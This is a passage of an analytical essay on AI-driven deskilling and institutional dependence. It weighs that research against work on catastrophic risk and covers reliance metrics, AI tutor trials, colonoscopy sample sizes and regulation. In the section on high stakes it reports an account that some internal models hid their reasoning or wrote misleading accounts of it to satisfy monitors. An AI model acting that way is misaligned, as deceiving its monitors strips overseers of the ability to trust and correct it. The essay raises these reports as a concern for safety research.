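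Other fields have produced most of what is known about deskilling. Gastroenterologists ran the colonoscopy studies, psychologists tested the pilots, and information systems researchers interviewed the accountants who had forgotten how to handle fixed assets. Chalkidis and Søgaard rely on such work. They cite a trial by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which almost 1,000 management consultants took on unfamiliar data science tasks. The consultants who had AI did better work but were worse at answering technical questions about it and at recognising the AI's limitations. They also cite a survey of more than 300 office workers, published at a conference on human-computer interaction, in which people who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.

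Quite a few people already study deskilling, and an AI safety researcher who tried to repeat the Polish study would probably do it worse than a gastroenterologist. But doctors and teachers mostly can't change the AI systems they test. They can't retrain a finished product to leave more of the thinking to its users, which is one of the remedies Chalkidis and Søgaard propose. They also can't see the supplier's records of how people use it. Research that needs this kind of access is neglected, and a few dozen people may be enough to do it.

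Institutional dependence probably divides in a similar way. Hospital managers don't need AI safety researchers to count the staff who can still read scans unaided. But finding out whether two suppliers' models make the same mistakes on the same scans requires someone who knows how to test models.

### High stakes and little time

The case for assigning nearly all safety researchers to catastrophic risks became stronger in November 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that researchers have no technical way to control the most advanced ones. In internal tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of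 it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies were hardly reassuring. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

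Time may also be short. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

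*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must have boosted researchers' labour if overall progress has doubled. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power has not grown faster, algorithms must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. If the acceleration causes further acceleration, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

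That extrapolation rests on uncertain figures. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, though it says they may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Even so, a short timetable is still too likely to ignore.

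Deskilling research is much less useful if AI systems far more capable than people arrive soon. A study of what a year of AI use does to doctors takes at least a year, and then someone has to analyse it, publish it and persuade hospitals to act. By then, the results may describe a kind of work that no longer exists. The main link between deskilling and catastrophe is also weaker if models can deceive expert monitors, because keeping reviewers in practice mainly helps them catch faults that a skilled person would notice.

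The same acceleration also gives a reason to study these harms now. If AI now multiplies researchers' labour, a shortage of people may soon be less of a limit on some kinds of safety work. But AI can't shorten the year it takes to observe how a year without practice affects a doctor. Anyone who thinks there is a fair chance of slower progress, and wants to know in 2029 what AI has done to human skill, has to begin measuring now. Recording unassisted performance before a tool arrives is particularly urgent, because nobody can do it afterwards. This is a good reason to start some cheap measurements, but not to move the people trying to work out how to control the strongest models.

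Work on present-day harms gets quicker feedback and could give institutions practice. For example, if a regulator required the suppliers of scan-reading tools to report how doctors perform without them, it would learn whether AI companies hand over unwelcome data and whether its own staff can interpret that data. If the staff can't, it would be much better to find out when the danger is missed adenomas than when it is a model that nobody can contain.

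It is less clear how far such lessons would carry over. A deskilled doctor isn't trying to hide anything from the hospital, while some of the models Mills describes had written false accounts of their reasoning. A company would also resist an order to withdraw its best model much more than it would resist a reporting requirement. Present-day harms can therefore prepare a regulator for the more ordinary parts of a crisis, such as getting data and deciding quickly. A few well-chosen cases would probably provide most of that practice, and deskilling need not be one of them.

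### Different people and different methods

Few people can tell whether a model is concealing its reasoning, and training more takes time. If one of them spends a year finding out how an insurance office would sort claims without AI, hardly anyone else can do the work they would otherwise have done. This is a serious objection to asking existing safety researchers to change subject.

Scarcity is a weaker objection to including deskilling in the field at all, since the people best suited to studying it usually couldn't have done the other work. 80,000 Hours considers personal fit for this reason. A specialist in medical education who joined an AI safety institute would cost it a salary, but wouldn't leave a gap in its work on deceptive models. The simple sum in the table treats researchers as interchangeable, but they often can't move between topics as easily as money can.

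Work on deskilling and work on catastrophic risks compete mainly for money, management time and access to governments, and only occasionally for a particular scientist. An institute with money for ten posts can't hire ten people for each subject, and its director has limited time to supervise them or brief ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute has to choose between subjects within a single budget.

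People who want a narrow agenda can use this reply to argue that if studying deskilling takes different people with different methods, there is little reason to put them in the same institute. A researcher who runs experiments on models may be a poor judge of a hospital trial, so a combined field could fund weak trials that a medical research council would have turned down. It may make more sense for a medical funder to pay for the trial and an AI company to provide the tool and its usage records.

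That arrangement would suit most research on doctors' skills, but it works less well for research on the skills of people who supervise AI systems. Testing whether engineers get worse over many months at noticing faults in code written by a model takes knowledge of both models and people. Medical funders have no reason to pay for such a study, and AI companies may not want to publish the result. If a safety institute could spare only one post for deskilling, studying these engineers would be a better use of it than studying colonoscopy.

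### Diluting the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing this and getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans should have different names, because it is usually wiser to "think about different problems differently". He also guessed that researchers who study bias were broadening the word "safety" in order to end efforts to prevent extinction.

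The guess about motives doesn't fit everyone. Kasirzadeh, for example, wants AI safety to cover more than extinction but has also written at length about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Still, a broad label can mislead people whatever the motives of those who use it. AI conferences published more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, but most of them were not about keeping AI under control. A minister who heard only the total might conclude that many researchers were working on that problem. The broad label would have done harm if the minister then decided that the problem needed no more money.

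Reporting a single total causes the damage in this case, and giving the number of papers on each harm would easily prevent it. Leaving deskilling out of the total would barely help, since research on false information and discrimination already makes up most of it.

A narrow definition of safety can also mislead. Alondra Nelson has argued in *Science* that advanced technologies, "left unchecked, are used to pursue power and profit" at the expense of rights and democracy, and that making AI safe therefore includes protecting those values. Suppose a company thoroughly tests whether its model can help people make biological weapons, then sells it to schools, where pupils use it to avoid learning mathematics. If safety means only the absence of catastrophe, the company can truthfully advertise the product as safe, even though parents would reasonably take the word to mean more.

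Companies could abuse the broad meaning just as easily. A developer might publish dozens of studies on how its assistant helps students learn, present them as safety work, and say little about an internal model it can't control. Changing the definition won't prevent either abuse, so a buyer or regulator has to ask which harms the company tested for and what it found.

### Political costs and public support

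Some people fear that including contentious subjects in AI safety will bring political trouble to everyone in the field. Albergotti reported in 2024 that an attendee at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that combining content moderation with efforts against biological weapons might lead conservatives to see all of AI safety as "woke AI". The investor Mike Solana already suspected that the confusion of terms was deliberate and that it helped people preoccupied with diversity.

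Events in Britain partly support this. The AI Security Institute dropped bias from its agenda in 2025 but kept its work on dangerous capabilities. Having covered such a contentious subject doesn't seem to have harmed the institute's other work, although a less friendly government might have closed the whole institute.

Deskilling is a politically safer subject. The British institute named over-reliance as a concern after dropping bias, and no political party wants doctors to miss more cancers. Nelson pointed out to Albergotti that addressing other present-day harms, such as those to young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, had some support from both American parties. Proposed remedies might still meet opposition. A rule requiring hospitals to have doctors regularly work without AI would cost money, and AI suppliers would have good reason to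 oppose it.

Addressing present-day harms might even make AI safety more popular. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation. People find it hard to think about their own deaths or to grasp exponential growth, and stories about extinction have little to do with their own lives. People become more concerned when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health.

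Deskilling isn't among those examples, and it may be harder to campaign on, because people who are losing a skill often like the tool responsible. Support for action on one harm also may not extend to another. A voter who wants limits on chatbots for children may not support limits on how companies train their most capable models, and a government could impose the first without the second. A campaign would help with both only if it asked for something both need, such as giving independent evaluators access to models before and after release.

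### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the narrow agenda make a similar complaint about the attention given to extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint is reasonable if attention to one harm takes attention away from another.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. To keep differences in writing style from affecting the results,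 the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In later versions, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did.

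One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, those who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The earlier result was probably a fluke. People in every group of the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

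This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or unemployment. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. The ratings also can't show how people would choose between the two kinds of harm, because someone can rate both nine out of ten and still want the government to spend all its money on one of them. In the third experiment, participants gave existential risks about the same score for impact as immediate ones, although extinction would kill everyone.

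Some readers have taken the result much further. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it to argue that the common claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms "simply is not true". In economics, complements are goods that people want together, like printers and ink, while substitutes replace one another. Worries may well be complements, since someone who starts to distrust AI for one reason may notice others, but research posts are substitutes whenever the budget is fixed. If a foundation has money for ten fellowships and gives eight to people working on catastrophic risks, two are left for everyone else, however concerned its staff are about present-day harms.

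The people who make these decisions are also very unlike a sample of the public. A few foundations, companies and ministers control much of the money, and if one of them changed their mind, it could matter more than a small shift among millions of voters. When the British government took bias off its institute's agenda, public concern about bias may not have changed.

Hoes and Gilardi also tested only the distraction that *Nature* feared, and found that extinction stories leave concern about bias intact. Their result doesn't show whether work on deskilling and other present-day harms will draw money and attention away from preventing catastrophe, which is what people who want a narrow agenda fear.

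Grant records and job advertisements would be better evidence on both fears. Researchers could compare spending on each kind of harm before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, when attention to catastrophe rose suddenly. If funders increased spending on catastrophe and cut spending on present-day harms by a similar amount, the critics would have a strong case, whatever public surveys showed. If both grew, present-day harms might still have received more without the statement. Comparing funders that took up catastrophe with similar funders that didn't would help to test this.

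## What safety work on deskilling and dependence consists of

Safety work on deskilling and institutional dependence can try to change the AI systems, the organisations that use them, or the rules that apply to both. The best evidence so far is about AI tutors for students. There are also sensible measures for hospitals and insurers, but most of the evidence for them comes from other industries.

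### Measuring reliance and skill

Developers need a way to measure over-reliance before they can tell whether they have reduced it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review the usual methods. In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to match the advice. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

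weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 40, is told 60 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75.

Neither measure works when someone asks a chatbot for a whole report, because there is no first answer to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text survives into the final version and tracking whether people check its sources. They also suggest planting errors to compare how often people accept wrong and right output. Someone who accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones is hardly checking.

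But people can pass all these tests and still be losing a skill. A doctor who accepts every correct mark the aid makes on the colonoscopy screen and rejects every false one is relying on it appropriately. Only a test without the aid would show whether that doctor can still find growths alone.

Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to look at outcomes, and to call reliance on a model over-reliance when the user doesn't get the result they wanted. This makes sense for open-ended tasks, but two students can type the same request for an essay when one wants something to hand in and the other wants to learn to write. A developer who sees only the conversation can't tell which student got the result they wanted.

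*StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill, because it scores AI tutors by how much their students learn. The researchers randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring on material for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. They added new AI models as they were released. Students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

A developer could test an ordinary assistant in a similar way, by having people work with it for some weeks and then testing them without it. This would be much slower than running an automatic benchmark. The results might also be much worse than those in *StudentBench*, since a tutor is supposed to teach, while most people use an assistant to get something done.

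### Should an assistant hold back the answer?

Chalkidis and Søgaard want assistants to use *critical AI feedback*, their term for asking users questions that make them think instead of giving a complete answer. They tried this on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, by adding a short instruction to balance users' requests against "protecting the user's cognitive abilities". When asked for a recipe, the model normally wrote a long answer. With the instruction, it first asked questions, some of which the user might need to check the fridge to answer.

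They present three such conversations but tested none of them on users. The examples show that a few sentences can change how a model behaves, but not that the change preserves anyone's skill. Questions about what is in the fridge may only lead to a better recipe, and someone who wanted to learn to cook would need to plan some of the dish themselves.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest going further and rewarding models during training for keeping users thinking. Developers already train models partly on people's ratings, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that raters often prefer a confident answer whether or not it is correct, so the new reward would have to counteract that preference.

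Chalkidis and Søgaard's other proposal is to get people to take breaks from the assistant. A soft limit would be a suggestion to take a break, and a hard limit would shut the service off after a set amount of use. They expect many people to ignore soft limits, as smokers ignore the warnings on cigarette packets. Hard limits are technically easy to impose, since companies already cut off free users who use up their allowance.

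Hard limits seem better suited to addiction, which Chalkidis and Søgaard also worry about, than to deskilling. A student can have a chatbot write an essay in two minutes without coming near a time limit. A screening aid that shut off at noon would give the doctor some practice, but patients seen in the afternoon would lose the benefit of the aid.

### What happened when tutors held back

AI tutors are a good test of these ideas because several of them already withhold answers. In the trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot harmed students' exam results, but a tutor that gave hints did not. Trials reported in 2026 had more varied results.

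| Trial | How students used the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 12 secondary schools | In pairs, in lessons planned and led by their teachers | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Alone, by choosing to ask for help during practice | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| One US university | Through a tutor built into their courses | Negative |
| 19 universities | Through tools that instructors designed for their own classes | +0.26 to +0.32 |

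*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in some of their lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and then the teacher led a discussion and summed up. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. Students used it for about 15 hours on average over the trial.

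The gain was enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 (almost no gain) to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google makes the product and ran the trial, but it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. The trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary ones, so it can't show how much of the gain came from withholding answers.

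An AI tutor tested in Tennessee also withheld answers, but most students hardly used it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students who were behind in mathematics and had daily catch-up sessions. Some year groups practised on the Khan Academy website, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked it for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

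The gains were about what Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from Khan Academy without AI. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so Khanmigo may have contributed something, but there is no sign that it added much.

The negative result at the US university comes from *The effects of course-integrated AI tutoring on student performance and engagement* (2026), a randomised trial by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and others. Li, Bray and colleagues cite it in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) as an example of what happens when a university imposes one tool on everybody.

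In their own trial, Li and colleagues let instructors design whatever tools they thought would help their classes. Some built tutors that asked questions, and others built simulations or characters for students to interview. Most instructors required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use these tools straight away or a term later, and compared results with those from earlier years. They counted only exams on which students could not have used AI, which were usually supervised and taken on paper.

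Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their students. This is plausible and fits the Sierra Leone trial, where teachers planned lessons around a standard product. But neither trial included a group that used the same AI without a teacher directing how, and Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which designs worked. The trials in the table also involved very different students, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

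Making students wait for help can also lower their exam scores. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an exam with prize money or other incentives. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, and others only after reading on their own. Those with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

It may be better to give students help after they make a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that this made them more likely to get the next attempt right, but found only marginal evidence that they remembered more later.

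On this evidence, withholding answers helps when a teacher or the task makes students do the thinking, and does little when students can ignore the tutor. All these trials involved learners, so they don't show how to keep an experienced doctor's skills from declining. A screening aid could perhaps wait a second or two before marking a growth, to give the doctor a chance to spot it first. Researchers would have to check that doctors don't move the camera past the growth before the mark appears.

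### Practice, staffing and exit tests

Hospitals and insurers can act without waiting for developers to redesign anything, most obviously by having staff do some of the work without AI. The studies of airline pilots support this, and American rules already require nuclear operators to keep in practice.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unassisted detection rate fell even though they still worked without the aid on many days. If the cause was a habit of waiting for the software, switching between assisted and unassisted days may not break it. A month without the aid might work better than the same number of days spread over a year. Researchers tested experienced doctors in Norway after the aid had been permanently removed and found no clear loss.

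Unassisted work also needs to be compulsory. Training was optional at the accounting firm whose staff forgot how to handle fixed assets, and they regained the skill after managers made the training compulsory.

The number of staff an insurer needs to keep for outages depends on how well they can still sort claims by hand. Suppose 100 of the claims it receives each day are too urgent to wait out an outage. If a practised person can sort 50 claims a day, two people are enough. If people out of practice can sort only 20, the insurer needs five. A minimum staffing rule based only on the number of people would treat two practised sorters and two out-of-practice ones as equally good.

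The insurer could find out which kind it has by running a drill. Staff could sort a batch of old claims without seeing the tool's decisions, so customers need not be kept waiting. Managers could time them and compare the results with what later turned out to be right. The batch should include some of the odd cases that an experienced sorter would recognise, because staff may lose the ability to spot these without getting any slower at routine claims.

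An *exit test* checks whether the organisation could leave its supplier. Before signing a contract, the insurer could ask for a month of sample records in the format it would receive if it left, load them into a rival product and see what breaks. The best time to ask is before signing, because the supplier still wants the sale. The insurer would need to repeat the test every year or so, since most of the dependence builds up after the purchase.

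The test should cover people's work as well as the software. At the Pentagon, swapping the model was the quick part of replacing Claude. The accounting firm would have benefited from running its old and new systems side by side on a few clients' accounts. The figures would have differed, and someone would have had to find out why while the old software was still available.

### How many colonoscopies does it take to notice?

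A hospital can use its unassisted colonoscopies to check whether its doctors are losing skill. Suppose a department wants to be able to notice a fall as large as the one in Poland, from a detection rate of 28.4% to 22.4%. It will compare two periods. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of unassisted colonoscopies it needs in each period is roughly

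n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.284 and 0.224, this is 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820.

Smaller falls take far more colonoscopies to detect. The table assumes a department of ten doctors who each do 300 unassisted colonoscopies a year.

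| Fall from 28.4% | Colonoscopies needed in each period | Time for one doctor | Time for the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 18.4% | 280 | 11 months | 1 month |
| To 22.4% | 820 | 2.7 years | 3 months |
| To 25.4% | 3,400 | 11 years | 14 months |
| To 26.4% | 7,800 | 26 years | 2.6 years |

A department can detect a loss of six percentage points, but a single doctor's results are nearly useless for this. If a doctor's rate had really fallen by six points, comparing 100 colonoscopies from each period would have about a one-in-six chance of producing a statistically significant result. In Norway, one of the less experienced doctors went from 22.9% before the aid to 17.6% after it, but the second figure was three patients out of 17, and one more would have made it 23.5%.

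Even researchers can plan for too small a sample. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370.

The department's timings are also optimistic, because a hospital that has bought an aid will use it most of the time. If doctors do one colonoscopy in five without it, collecting 820 takes 16 months. If the aid adds between 2.2 and 8.8 percentage points to the detection rate, as the studies in China and elsewhere suggest, between 18 and 72 of those 820 patients will have adenomas that doctors miss but would have found with it. A hospital that keeps good records from before the aid arrived can use them for the first period instead of withholding the aid from patients.

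A fall in the rate doesn't prove that anyone has lost skill, because the rate also depends on the mix of patients. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If a tenth of a department's caseload shifted from the first group to the second, its rate would drop by four percentage points with no change in skill. Rates also differ between doctors, and ranged from 12% to 37% among experienced doctors before the aid arrived. So the department should compare each doctor with their own earlier results, allow for the mix of patients, and then combine the comparisons.

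A hospital could test individual doctors by showing them all the same recorded colonoscopies with known growths, so that differences between their patients don't affect the results. The test may overestimate how well they do in routine work, since people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

### A safety case for the colonoscopy aid

The hospital could bring these measures together in a safety case, setting out why the aid is acceptably safe to use. Fearnley and Habli stress that safety depends on the context in which people use a system. For a hospital, that context includes the days when the aid is off. Its safety case might make four claims:

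1. Doctors here find more adenomas with the aid than they did before it arrived.
2. When they work without it, their detection rate stays above a stated minimum.
3. The hospital would notice within a stated time if the rate fell below that minimum.
4. It would then do something effective about it.

Writing the claims down makes the weak ones easier to see. Suppose the aid adds 2.2 points and doctors work without it in a fifth of colonoscopies. Patients as a group are then better off with the aid unless unassisted detection falls by more than 8.8 points. The hospital might set its minimum at 25.4%, a fall of three points, to leave a wide margin. But at 600 unassisted colonoscopies a year, the hospital would need nearly six years to detect a fall that small, so the third claim would be false. If the minimum were 22.4%, the hospital could expect to detect a fall to that level in 16 months.

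The fourth claim is the hardest to support, because there is little evidence on which kind of retraining works fastest.

Someone also has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A fall of six points would still leave patients better off on average, but the one in five whom doctors examine without the aid would be worse off. The calculation can't show whether that is fair, though the hospital could make it fairer by using the aid for the patients most likely to benefit.

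### What laws and company policies ask for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI used in medical devices generally counts as high-risk, so the colonoscopy aid would probably be covered. An insurer's claims tool probably wouldn't be, because the Act's list for insurance includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

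These rules nearly address deskilling, since a hospital whose doctors can no longer find growths without the aid arguably lacks competent overseers. But unlike American rules for nuclear operators, the Act requires neither tests of unaided skill nor a set amount of practice.

The Act also required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI have enough *AI literacy*, meaning an understanding of how AI works and where it can fail. This is useful, but it is different from being able to do the work. A doctor could know all the aid's weaknesses and still miss the growths it misses. ChatGPT's errors misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training.

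In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's provisions, including those on high-risk systems, and easing the AI literacy duty. Chalkidis and Søgaard see this as part of a wider trend toward deregulation, along with the American government's plan to win the AI race by removing red tape.

Institutional dependence gets more attention in financial law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to maintain and test plans for leaving technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A European insurer could satisfy this by arranging to move to another AI supplier. That would protect it if its current supplier failed or raised prices, but its staff might still be unable to sort claims without AI.

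Chalkidis and Søgaard say China is the only country whose recent legislation directly addresses the harms that concern them. China's 2026 interim measures on human-like interactive AI services include mental health risk assessments, limits on time spent and reminders meant to bring users back to reality, though Chalkidis and Søgaard say the exact scope is unclear. The measures seem to have been written for companion chatbots, so they may not cover tools that don't imitate a person, such as a claims tool or a screening aid that draws boxes around growths.

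OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed "human agency" among its values since October 2026. That value could justify an assistant that offers a student a hint first, but it could equally justify giving adults whatever answer they ask for. To know whether the policy protects people's skills, OpenAI would have to measure what users can do without the model. Chalkidis and Søgaard found little on deskilling in the technical documents that leading developers published up to 2025.

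Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators can't enforce rules on over-reliance without precise measures of it. A few such measures already exist for deskilling. A regulator could require hospitals to report unassisted detection rates for whole departments, then pool the results to detect smaller losses than any one hospital could. Such a rule would be much harder to write for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for thousands of tasks.

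### Who would choose the slower tool?

Most of these measures make AI less convenient. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no commercial reason for companies to adopt them, since an assistant that asks questions looks like a worse product and one that tells people to take a break loses traffic. Customers aren't asking for them either. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, most of the people who had AI help with fractions mainly asked for answers. In Tennessee, according to Chalkbeat, some students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the solutions.

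Having staff encourage people to use a learning tool increases their use of it only a little. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor for young children. Nearly half of the children left to use it on their own never opened it, although they had time set aside for it. Adults whose job was to keep them engaged raised average use by one to four minutes a week.

The students in the trial by Li and colleagues were more willing. Of those who answered a survey, 16 times as many said the AI tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Fewer than half of the students responded, however, and satisfied students may have been more likely to respond. When asked what they valued most, 49% mentioned practice and preparing for exams, and only 2% mentioned help with critical thinking.

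These students would have to take an exam without AI, so a tool that made them practise gave them something they wanted. Doctors who use a screening aid usually have no such exam, and neither do claims offices. If a hospital tested its doctors without the aid every year, the doctors would have a reason to want an aid that maintained their skills, and the hospital would have a reason to ask suppliers for evidence that their products did this. A supplier could then make money from a product that preserved skill.

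The test takes time and money, and a hospital that skips it will look more efficient until the aid fails. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring the test of every hospital that uses an aid. Insurers would be harder to persuade, because customers compare them on price and can't see whether anyone in the office still knows how to sort a claim.
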